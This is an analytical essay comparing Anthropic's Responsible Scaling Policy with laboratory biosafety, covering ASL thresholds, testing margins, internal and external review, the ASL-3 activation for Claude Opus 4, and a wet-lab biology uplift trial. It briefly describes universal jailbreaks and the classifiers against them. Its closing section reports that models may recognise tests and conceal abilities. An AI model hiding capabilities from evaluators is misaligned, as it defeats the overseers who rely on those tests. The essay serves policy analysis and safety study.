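Suppose Anthropic is training a successor to an ASL-2 model. It tests for signs of ASL-3 each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) grows fourfold. It also tests every three months, in case new tools or further training have made a model more capable. Anthropic aimed to set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin. If the danger began at 600 units of effective compute, the tests would trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would show no warning sign, but the next test would come at 396, still below the danger point.

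Once a test triggers, training may continue only if the ASL-3 containment measures are in place and Anthropic has defined ASL-4 and the tests for it. If the measures are missing, the company pauses training and checks whether its tests were too cautious. It then writes better tests or waits for the safeguards. If the model has already passed the real threshold, the company immediately locks down the weights, and senior executives consider whether to delete them.

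After Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model, it must still put the ASL-3 deployment measures in place before anyone can use the model. Meanwhile, it tests for signs of ASL-4. If it finds them, it needs ASL-4 containment measures and a definition of ASL-5 before it trains further.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano, who developed much of the thinking behind METR's framework, called the promise to define ASL-4 one of the most valuable parts of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's board had to approve the definition, as it did any change to the policy, but Christiano wanted effective independent oversight. Without it, a company would write its own next set of requirements shortly before they applied.

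Timing was another problem because Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to require new research and several years of planning, but did not have to define the level until it was ready to train an ASL-3 model. It published its early guesses partly so that preparation could begin sooner. If models reached the next level before the security work was finished, the company would face a long pause even if it had kept every promise.

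### A licence, a halt or a ceiling

With a single licence, an outside body would approve or refuse each model. The developer would have to prove its case to someone who does not profit from the decision, and the public could easily see whether a model had been approved. But a yes-or-no decision doesn't account for how people will use the model. Under its policy, Anthropic could keep an ASL-3 model in secure storage before it was fit for release, or give a few vetted cancer researchers access to its risky biology skills. A regulator could also combine licences with levels, as Canada does for laboratories that handle human pathogens.

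Karnofsky had moved closer to the licensing model by 2026. He thought specific lists of safeguards made sense for ASL-3, which Anthropic had put into practice, but he believed nobody knew enough to write such lists for much more capable systems. For those systems, he preferred something like American drug regulation, in which developers would have to argue that the risks were low.

An unconditional halt has the advantage that it doesn't rely on anyone's tests. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A commenter defending the letter on Hubinger's post was not confident that each tenfold increase in training computation carried less than a 1% risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected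 deaths per increase.

Christiano agreed that a halt could reduce risk more than graded policies if it was global, lasting and well enforced, and also covered the production of some computing hardware. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, but that if this left a 1% chance of extinction, people could reasonably object to the word "responsible". But he and Karnofsky worried that a partial halt could push development to countries with weaker rules, or let chips and better methods accumulate and produce a burst of progress when the halt ended.

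Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask developers to write that condition into their policies. A supporter of the letter replied that nobody should presume a pause will end. The supporter argued that outside organisations should have to be convinced the work is safe before a company resumes it, because a company that stops only until it believes this itself faces the same competition as before.

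A fixed ceiling would limit the risk that remains after safeguards. Sixteen companies accepted a version of this in 2024, when they promised to say which risks they would find intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that limit. Unlike a list of dangerous capabilities, a ceiling also covers hazards that nobody listed. Simeon Campos made a related case for established risk management in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*. However, the risk is hard to estimate. Capability levels partly avoid that estimate, since testers can check whether a model completes a task without knowing how likely it is to cause a disaster.

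### Objections to the levels

The thresholds between levels can look arbitrary. Anthropic set its threshold for autonomous abilities at half of a list of tasks, and it could have chosen 40% or 60%. Hubinger replied that most dangerous capabilities probably rise together, so a rough test of one gives warning of the others. Christiano put the chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. If a threshold comes early enough, its exact position matters less. But early thresholds also catch harmless models, and METR warned that tests might produce constant false alarms.

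A numbered scale may also lead people to assume that every level is manageable. One critic of Hubinger's post said such policies assume that scaling is nearly harmless until a model triggers a test, and that a substantial period then follows before models can cause extinction. Another objected that tests for every known problem cannot rule out an unknown one. Hubinger hoped that developers would eventually have to show they understood a model's inner workings well enough to notice such problems, though he acknowledged that nobody could do this yet.

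METR allowed for levels that no one could manage. It said a developer might have to pause indefinitely if a model could cause human extinction or automate AI research, because adequate protection might require major scientific advances. The Asilomar scientists went further in 1975 and listed experiments that nobody should do under any containment then available. Anthropic's 2023 levels included no such list, and the company hoped its framework would extend to extremely powerful AI.

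The undefined levels drew the sharpest criticism. A participant in *What's up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* complained that people were confusing Anthropic's policy, the only one that existed then, with an ideal version that METR's staff had in mind. A commenter on Hubinger's post thought the policy was acceptable as an outline, but wanted Anthropic to publish its best current safety plan for ASL-4 and explain why that plan would not be good enough, which would have shown readers how much was missing.

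Hubinger defended leaving an explicit gap in safety policies for models capable of taking over. He argued that developers did not know how to show such models were safe, and that admitting this would let them make useful commitments while researchers worked on the problem. His plan relied on someone filling the gap before such models were built, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to define each level in advance.

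## Which parts of the biosafety system carry over to AI?

Graded safeguards carry over from biosafety to AI fairly well, but the arrangements for checking them carry over badly because Anthropic writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and chooses most of the people who review that decision. The table compares laboratory biosafety with version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force in May 2025 when the company first released a model under ASL-3 safeguards.

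| Biosafety | Anthropic's policy | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological agent | AI model | Partial | A model has many unrelated abilities, and new tools or training can add more |
| Risk group | Capability threshold | Partial | A risk group rates a whole organism, while a threshold describes one ability |
| Biosafety level | Set of ASL safeguards | Close | ASL safeguards also cover use by the public |
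| Biosafety committee | Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive and board | Partial | Two executives make the decision |
| Outside inspection | Reviewers and testers who work by agreement with Anthropic | Missing | The policy gives no outside body the right to inspect the company or stop its work |
| Accident reporting | Notice to the US government of dangerous models; some public disclosure | Partial | No deadlines and no shared record of accidents |

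### Agents and models

A pathogen and a model can both multiply once somebody takes a copy, and both are risky to store as well as to use. But unlike a virus in a freezer, which stays about as dangerous as it was, a stored model can become more dangerous as people find better prompts, tools and training methods for it. For this reason, Anthropic counted six months of such improvements as grounds for full testing again, even for an existing model.

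AI models are also sold to the public, unlike pathogens such as Ebola virus, so the biosafety levels have no equivalent of the deployment half of an AI safety level, which limits what customers can get a model to do. The security half is closer to laboratory containment, although it mainly guards against theft, while containment mainly guards against accidents.

Risk groups and capability thresholds both describe the hazard separately from the precautions. NIH can usually draw on real infections when it assigns an organism to a risk group, but Anthropic has to judge whether a model could contribute to a kind of catastrophe that no model has yet caused. Anthropic also judges each ability separately, so a model can be close to the threshold for weapons and far from the one for automating AI research.

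### When one label means two things

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic used "ASL-3" for a set of safeguards and, as shorthand, for any model that needed them. Calling a model "ASL-3" could therefore mean either that it needed the safeguards or that it already had them. The difference matters when a model has just become capable enough to need the safeguards, because they may not be in place yet.

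The double meaning also tied unrelated safeguards together. Under version 1.0, crossing either the misuse or the autonomy threshold required all the ASL-3 safeguards. A model that was good at copying itself but useless for weapons would still have needed many hours of testing by weapons experts before release.

Anthropic corrected this in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024 and used "ASL" only for safeguards. Two Capability Thresholds determined when the company had to strengthen its protections, and the Required Safeguards for each threshold determined which standard applied. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons needed both the ASL-3 security standard and the ASL-3 deployment standard. A model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, or dramatically speed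 up AI progress, needed at least the ASL-3 security standard. This let the company strengthen its defences against theft without also restricting what customers could ask.

Critics had asked for part of this change. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of version 1.0 by the think tank IAPS, recommended separate thresholds for different kinds of risk, such as biological misuse and cyber misuse, instead of a single one for "misuse". Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a danger to investigate but did not set a threshold for them.

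The 2024 arrangement closely resembles the division between risk groups and biosafety levels. The numbers Anthropic gave its thresholds in March 2025 can also cause a familiar confusion, because they don't always match the level of safeguards required. The weapons threshold that calls for ASL-3 safeguards became "CBRN-3", but the threshold for automating a junior researcher became "AI R&D-4" even though it calls for ASL-3 security. HIV's risk group and biosafety level can differ in the same way.

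A laboratory, however, considers both the risk group and the procedure before it picks a biosafety level, which is why SARS-CoV-2 has two levels for different procedures. Anthropic attached safeguards to each threshold in advance. Version 2.0 made some allowance for the type of use by letting internal users and vetted outsiders work under access controls and monitoring instead of the full protections for public use.

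### Who decides and who checks

An American biosafety committee includes two outsiders from the local community. Anthropic's nearest equivalent began as one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. In 2023 the company asked the officer to make sure it kept its commitments and to report to the board every quarter. By version 2.2 of the policy, the officer also approved training and release decisions, checked major contracts, received complaints about broken rules, and interpreted unclear passages.

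When a model needs full testing, one team at Anthropic writes a report on its dangerous abilities and a second team criticises the report. The second team does roughly the job of the outside reviewers in a laboratory's risk assessment. The officer and the chief executive then decide which safeguards the model needs. Before going ahead, they share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy did not require either body to agree.

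The chief executive also has to sell the model, so the decision is less independent than a committee's. Universities also benefit from the research their committees approve, but the two community members on each committee do not. Anthropic has some protections against a bad decision. Staff can report violations anonymously, and complaints about the officer can go to board members. In April 2026 the company gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of the policy's versions.

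Outside inspection is the weakest part of the comparison. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to commission a review about once a year of whether it had followed its own procedures. The review would not cover outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that the company had written a report on a model but would not be asked whether the report was right. IAPS had recommended outside scrutiny of both the test methods and the individual results, starting at ASL-3 or sooner. Version 3.0, from February 2026, came closer to that recommendation by adding a section on external review of risk reports. Since July 2026, at least one outside reviewer has had to evaluate each part of the unredacted report.

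Specialists outside Anthropic already test its models. The company leaves nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only the general results because the details are secret. But this is a partnership, and Anthropic's policy gives the agency no power to stop a release. In Canada, by contrast, a laboratory needs a licence to work with human pathogens. An American company that takes no NIH money is closer to Anthropic's position, since the BMBL is only advice.

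*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made a similar point about AI in May 2025, noting that company safety plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier models. Some American states have since passed such rules.

Accident reporting carries over only in part. Anthropic's 2023 ASL-3 measures included a process for telling other AI developers about the results of attack testing, national security threats, and models that might replicate themselves. The ASL-3 standard in version 2.2 of its policy no longer included this process. Instead, Anthropic promised to notify the US government whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, which is reporting a hazard rather than an accident. It also promised to periodically publish information about possible violations of the policy.

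In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also left basic prompting techniques out of some other tests, which could have made a model look less capable than it was. The company judged that the risk was minimal in every case. These disclosures resemble the near-miss reports that NIH now wants a national centre to collect, but they cover only one company, which decided what to include. Laboratories have more established reporting routines. Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022) lists procedures for reporting accidents and exposures among the main concerns of the biosafety manual's sixth edition.

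### The first use of ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had reached CBRN-3, the threshold that would require them. To judge whether a model has reached it, the company asks how much the model would help people who have money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise, compared with what they could have done using the internet in 2023.

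The company had expected the problem. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to be adequate, but it had improved on some biological tasks. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after that release to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if Anthropic had not yet shown that they were necessary.

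Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the new model reports mixed evidence:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without the model | Up to 2.8 times the score without the model is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, allowing five attempts | Below 50% rules out the need for ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% |
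| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |
| Designing DNA that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade suppliers' screening | Full success with at least one virus | No full success |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, but so was Claude Sonnet 3.7 |

The planning test was a small controlled trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan, and biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%. All of them still made critical errors.

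The increase of 2.53 times was only slightly below the acceptable limit. If the group without the model had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the 63% scored by the group with the model would have been an increase of almost 2.9 times. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. Deloitte's specialists also questioned the model for three days and found that it substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, although it made mistakes that would have caused many would-be attackers to fail. On the weapons questions, it did slightly worse than its predecessor.

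Anthropic applied the new safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them. It had found that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold, and it wanted practice running the safeguards before they became essential. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the launch announcement, presented the decision as one that Anthropic's policy allowed, since the company could always use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But the policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Applying the safeguards also let the company sell the model without waiting to find out whether it needed them.

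Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, raised scores in the planning trial by a factor of only 1.7 and stayed at ASL-2.

The new deployment safeguards mostly concerned biological weapons. They relied mainly on classifiers, separate language models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous material. To train the classifiers, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards reliably and repeatedly, because making a weapon takes many steps over a long time. An attacker who extracts one fact, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin, gains little.

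Slower systems look for attacks that got past the classifiers. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, watches forums and black markets for others, and aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate work. The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic repeated the biology prompts from one of its routine safety tests. However, attack testing had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said its first version would almost certainly be imperfect.

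Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Anyone who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and access expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software. A more experimental measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft.

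Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the range of threats this security had to protect against. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now also excluded every employee who had access to systems handling the weights or could request it, on the grounds that the dangers of a CBRN-3 model did not warrant that much protection. It may have been right, but a biosafety laboratory about to start work at BSL-3 can't edit the description of that level, because CDC and NIH write it.

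In other respects, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a careful laboratory treats a poorly understood microbe. Under the BMBL, a new relative of a BSL-4 virus stays at BSL-4 until scientists know enough to move it. The Asilomar scientists also wanted protections to start strict and loosen with experience. Anthropic likewise reserved the right to return the model to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it was below the ASL-3 threshold.

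This kind of caution requires a stricter level that is ready to use. A laboratory unsure about a BSL-3 agent can use a BSL-4 room if it has access to one. In May 2025, Anthropic had not yet written detailed requirements for ASL-4, though it had promised to describe them in a future update. It therefore had to show that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and it concluded that the model was far from that threshold. If it had been as uncertain about ASL-4 as it was about ASL-3, it would have had no finished standard to apply.

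### Manheim's objection and the replies

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024), David Manheim argues that comparisons of this kind do more harm than good. Manheim points to three differences, the first of which is what each hazard can attack. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and have been studied extensively. AI could attack bodies too, but also computer systems, courts, governments, infrastructure and the economy. People understand few of these well, and nobody designed them to withstand such an attack.

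The second difference Manheim describes is in how the harm can be reduced. Countries have health systems that can turn to fighting a pandemic, a treaty that bans biological weapons, and decades of work on laboratory accidents. For AI, Manheim found mostly theory, with at most a few thousand people working on the risks and perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year in funding.

The third is standards. Laboratories have known procedures, and health authorities know who should receive reports of disease. Manheim concedes that people often ignore the rules for agents whose danger is only suspected, but researchers generally accept precautions because the precautions protect them. In AI, according to Manheim, nobody had settled what developers should report or to whom, and many researchers opposed safeguards altogether.

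Some of Manheim's argument has become outdated since May 2024, because California and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to a public authority. Surveys of laboratory infections also cannot establish Manheim's claim that decades of effort have greatly reduced the rate of laboratory accidents. The point about self-protection holds up better. A careless virologist may be the first to fall ill, but an AI developer who releases a dangerous model is at no greater risk than anyone else, so voluntary rules are likely to work less well in AI than in a laboratory.

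The argument about what AI can attack applies less to the ASL-3 safeguards of 2025 than to AI risk in general. Anthropic had limited those safeguards largely to biological weapons, which do harm through human bodies, and biosecurity experts could tell the company which steps were hardest. It had set no threshold for cyberattacks, one of the areas where Manheim thinks biology is a poor guide.

One commenter objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems. Another doubted that any immunologist would call the field well understood. Manheim replied that immunologists at least have expensive but accepted ways to find out whether a treatment works, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

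A more basic reply was that whether two things are more alike than different depends on what someone wants to know. Two people may have nearly identical anatomy but quite different tastes in films. On this view, a difference between biology and AI matters only if it undermines the point someone is making. Another commenter thought the post itself showed how useful the comparison was, because Manheim had learned about AI risk by working through the differences.

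Manheim wrote in the post that similar strategies can sometimes work in both fields, and in the comments accepted narrow claims, such as that COVID-19 showed the value of acting early against something that grows exponentially. Manheim objected to the broad claim that "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are", and thought people were already making it carelessly. Separately, a commenter suggested that biosecurity has more in common with cybersecurity than with AI. Manheim agreed that many of the differences do not apply to that comparison, but doubted that cybersecurity is a good analogy for biological risk in general.

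Anthropic mostly uses the biosafety analogy in the narrow sense, because graded precautions do not depend on models behaving like microbes. Manheim's warning applies more to readers who see "modeled loosely after" biosafety levels and assume that the rest of the system, including its outside committee members and long record of accidents, also carried over to AI.

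## Can a level be assigned when the hazard is a capability?

A developer can assign a safety level to a model without knowing exactly what the model can do, but the level then reflects the developer's uncertainty as much as the model's abilities. Anthropic first responded to this uncertainty, in 2023, by planning to test often and leave a fixed margin for error. It dropped the fixed margin a year later because it could not say with confidence how large it should be. More elaborate tests have not removed the uncertainty. In 2025, an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners could not establish how much AI models help with dangerous biology, and newer models had come out before it ended.

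### Known microbes and new abilities

A biosafety officer deciding where staff should handle the tuberculosis bacterium can look up how it spreads, how often it kills and which drugs treat it. Doctors and microbiologists have collected these facts since the nineteenth century. The facts change, for example when drug-resistant strains appear, but usually slowly enough for the manuals to stay current.

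AI developers choose the data and the amount of training, then have to search the finished model for skills that nobody designed, whereas car engineers choose a top speed and then check that they have achieved it. Amodei could predict that more computation would make AI better in general, but not when a particular skill would appear, so he compared AI to a car that might suddenly gain a rocket boost.

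Testers can easily miss a capability if they use the wrong prompts or tools, or if the model refuses a task it could do. OpenAI counts refusals in its biology tests as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate, but a model's score can then rise just because it refuses more often.

Developers cannot responsibly test the most worrying skills directly, because that would mean letting a volunteer try to make a biological weapon. Testers instead use substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and laboratory work with harmless organisms. They then have to judge how well success on these substitutes predicts success at the real task.

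The results also go out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers of its current models. The company wrote that a small amount of further training can significantly change whether a model behaves as intended, so it expected nearly every newly fine-tuned model to need at least some of the behavioural checks repeated before wide use. It exempted only very small patches that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation.

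### Testing early, with a margin

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy dealt with unpredictable skills by testing at every fourfold rise in effective compute, with a sixfold safety margin. If D is the dangerous level of effective compute, a model just below the trigger at D/6 can reach at most 4 × D/6, or two thirds of D, by the next test. That leaves a factor of 1.5 to cover any delay in testing and any error in the tests.

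More generally, the highest point a model can reach unnoticed is the test interval divided by the buffer. If the tests bring out only part of what a model can do, the result has to be multiplied by the shortfall. For example, a shortfall of 1.5 means the model performs in tests like one with two thirds of its effective compute.

| Situation | Test interval | Buffer | Shortfall in testing | Highest point before the next test |
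|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 plan | 4× | 6× | None | 67% of D |
| More frequent tests, which Anthropic suggested for higher levels | 2× | 6× | None | 33% of D |
| Tests miss some ability | 4× | 6× | 1.5× | 100% of D |
| Tests miss a lot | 4× | 6× | 3× | 200% of D |
| The buffer is half as large as intended | 4× | 3× | None | 133% of D |

The margin was also short in time. Amodei said in 2023 that the computation available for AI was growing eightfold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take eight months, but the last factor of 1.5 only about ten weeks. Better training methods would shorten both periods. Anthropic's additional promise to test every three months was therefore a useful safeguard.

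The calculation is sound, but it depends on knowing D. Nobody had seen a model cross the dangerous level, so a sixth of that level couldn't be calculated. In practice, Anthropic chose tests it judged easier than the real danger. For autonomous abilities, it created the buffer by setting the threshold at half the sample tasks. The policy contains no calculation linking half the tasks to a sixth of the effective compute.

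The plan also assumed that danger rises fairly steadily with effective compute. Anthropic tracked effective compute through general measures of performance, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. But a dangerous skill may appear abruptly even while a model improves smoothly at predicting text, which was Amodei's concern. A buffer based on general performance gives little protection against such a jump.

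Chance also affects whether a model meets the threshold of passing at least three of the five sample tasks. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. If a model had exactly that success rate on each task and every try were independent, it would have a 65% chance of passing any one task and a 77% chance of passing at least three. The test would therefore miss such a model nearly a quarter of the time.

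Tests during training may make a model look weaker than it will soon be, because it has not yet had the later training that makes its abilities easy to use. Anthropic promised to give unfinished models some of this training before testing them. It also acknowledged that nobody could establish a true upper limit on what a model can do.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the science of testing was not mature enough to set the buffer's size precisely, and that specific methods could become outdated. It also replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of improvements to a model after its main training. The shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

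Version 2.0 also ended the use of tests fixed in advance. Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, including informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results. This better reflected what the company knew, but it made the policy harder to check, because an outsider can see that a company has missed a fourfold interval, while "sufficiently far" is a matter of judgement.

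Anthropic still uses a numerical limit for some purposes. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists developments that would cast doubt on its conclusions about sabotage by its models, including a new model with gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in training computation over the previous one. The company uses this limit to say when its evidence stops applying, and doesn't claim to know where the danger begins.

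### The "zone of ambiguity" in biology

In February 2026, Anthropic described its position on biology as a "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high. It had sought stronger evidence, partly by supporting a large wet-lab trial, in which people do physical experiments instead of answering questions on a computer. It described the results as still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

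Anthropic did not name the trial, but its description fits one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, helped fund the trial, and Anthropic staff were among those who helped design and run it.

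The researchers tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The first group could choose among the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

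Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a BSL-2 laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They got safety training and a goal for each task, but no written procedures or help from staff. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers kept the tasks separate, so nobody went through the whole process of building a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

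Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with models cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result of "no significant difference" is therefore much stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one that would still be worrying.

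The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers then combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

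Models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements and healthy cells better than text does. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since four in ten never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But those who used models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of use cannot easily explain the result.

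The results are very different on computer-based tasks, where language models appear to help beginners a great deal. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, their average score was 28% with models and 5% without. Both findings can be true, because knowing the right answer is only part of getting an experiment to work.

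People disagree about how large the remaining part is. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, or practical skill learned by doing. Their main example is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They warn that poor tests can create a false sense of security. The example shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without a teacher, but one success does not show how often others fail, and making explosives differs from growing a virus. The trial gives better evidence about typical beginners, though its participants had only eight weeks and a real attacker could take longer.

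Even a clear result would need interpreting. The trial surprised most specialists and forecasters, who had on average expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as high. A developer setting a threshold has to make the same kind of guess about how laboratory success affects risk.

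The other difficulty is that the trial was slow compared with the pace of model releases. Four new frontier models launched while it was running, according to an article by one of its senior researchers (METR, 2026). Participants could use GPT-5 only from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. The researchers published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but this trial took four people more than a year to set up and run.

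The METR article proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are any good, while developers continue to rely on quick tests for each release. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks, so money is not the main obstacle. The plan depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. It would not work for a model whose weights are already public, or if a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

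Until the developer has better evidence, it has to risk being either too cautious or not cautious enough. Anthropic chose to risk being too cautious with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

### What does a level measure?

Kasirzadeh treats the safety levels as a measurement model, which social scientists use to estimate things they cannot observe directly. A court, for example, cannot observe the risk that someone will reoffend, so it may estimate it from their criminal history. Anthropic likewise cannot observe the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe, so it estimates that risk from test scores, attempts to break the safeguards and the conditions of use, then expresses the result as a level.

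A good measurement has to be valid, meaning that it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning that different people get consistent results. Kasirzadeh found six problems in version 1.0 of the policy. One was the lack of a top level. The others concern what the levels leave out and what happens when they are wrong.

Anthropic assessed models one at a time, but an attacker can combine several. A capable model that refuses dangerous requests might handle the harmless parts of a plan, while a weaker model without safeguards handles the rest. Each model could pass its own tests. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but concedes that the results might not carry over to the real world. Any single company would find this problem hard to solve because it can test only the models it has access to.

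The policy also covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes, so it excluded slower or less direct routes, such as an arms race between countries over AI. Kasirzadeh is right that such harms could be as serious, but a wider definition would make the levels even harder to assign. Testers can check whether a model helps with a virology problem, but they have no test for whether its release will make a war more likely.

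Kasirzadeh also objects that Anthropic gave no rigorous reason for the figures in its definition of a catastrophe. A company could favour a higher figure to keep its model at a lower level. In practice, though, Anthropic assigned levels by asking whether models could do particular tasks, not by calculating expected deaths, so the choice of tasks affected the result more than the number of deaths in the definition.

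The fifth problem is that red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, cannot show that the model will never give a dangerous answer. Real attackers may be more inventive, and nobody can try every possible request. The sixth is that the policy did not hold developers responsible for false negatives, which are dangerous models they had placed at too low a level.

False negatives are particularly hard to correct in AI. When a laboratory underestimates a microbe, a worker's illness may reveal the mistake. An underestimated model may cause no visible harm until someone misuses it, so a clean record is weak evidence that its level was right. Kasirzadeh proposes making developers pay more when their classifications are inaccurate and setting up oversight panels drawn from different fields. The payments would require someone to establish the correct level first, which is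 the original problem. The panels would be easier to set up, since they could criticise a developer's reasoning without knowing the correct level.

For higher levels, Kasirzadeh recommends a larger buffer, longer testing and gradual release, and would require the developer to show that a model is safe. Two weeks after the article appeared, Anthropic stopped defining its buffer with a number. Its new requirement for a positive safety argument was closer to what Kasirzadeh wanted, but the company still judged that argument itself.

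Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that validity is still a problem. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, models reach this threshold if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to increase further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

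The second test requires Anthropic to compare actual progress with progress in a world without advanced AI tools, which nobody can observe. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excluded cases in which progress stays constant or slows but would have been much slower without AI, because there would be little reason to expect further acceleration. The company acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

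### Models that notice the test

An AI model might behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a bacterium grows the same way whether or not a researcher is measuring it. Anthropic warned in 2023 that an ASL-4 model might understand its situation well enough to conceal its abilities in some tests. This was speculation about future systems, but by 2026 developers were reporting that models sometimes recognise tests.

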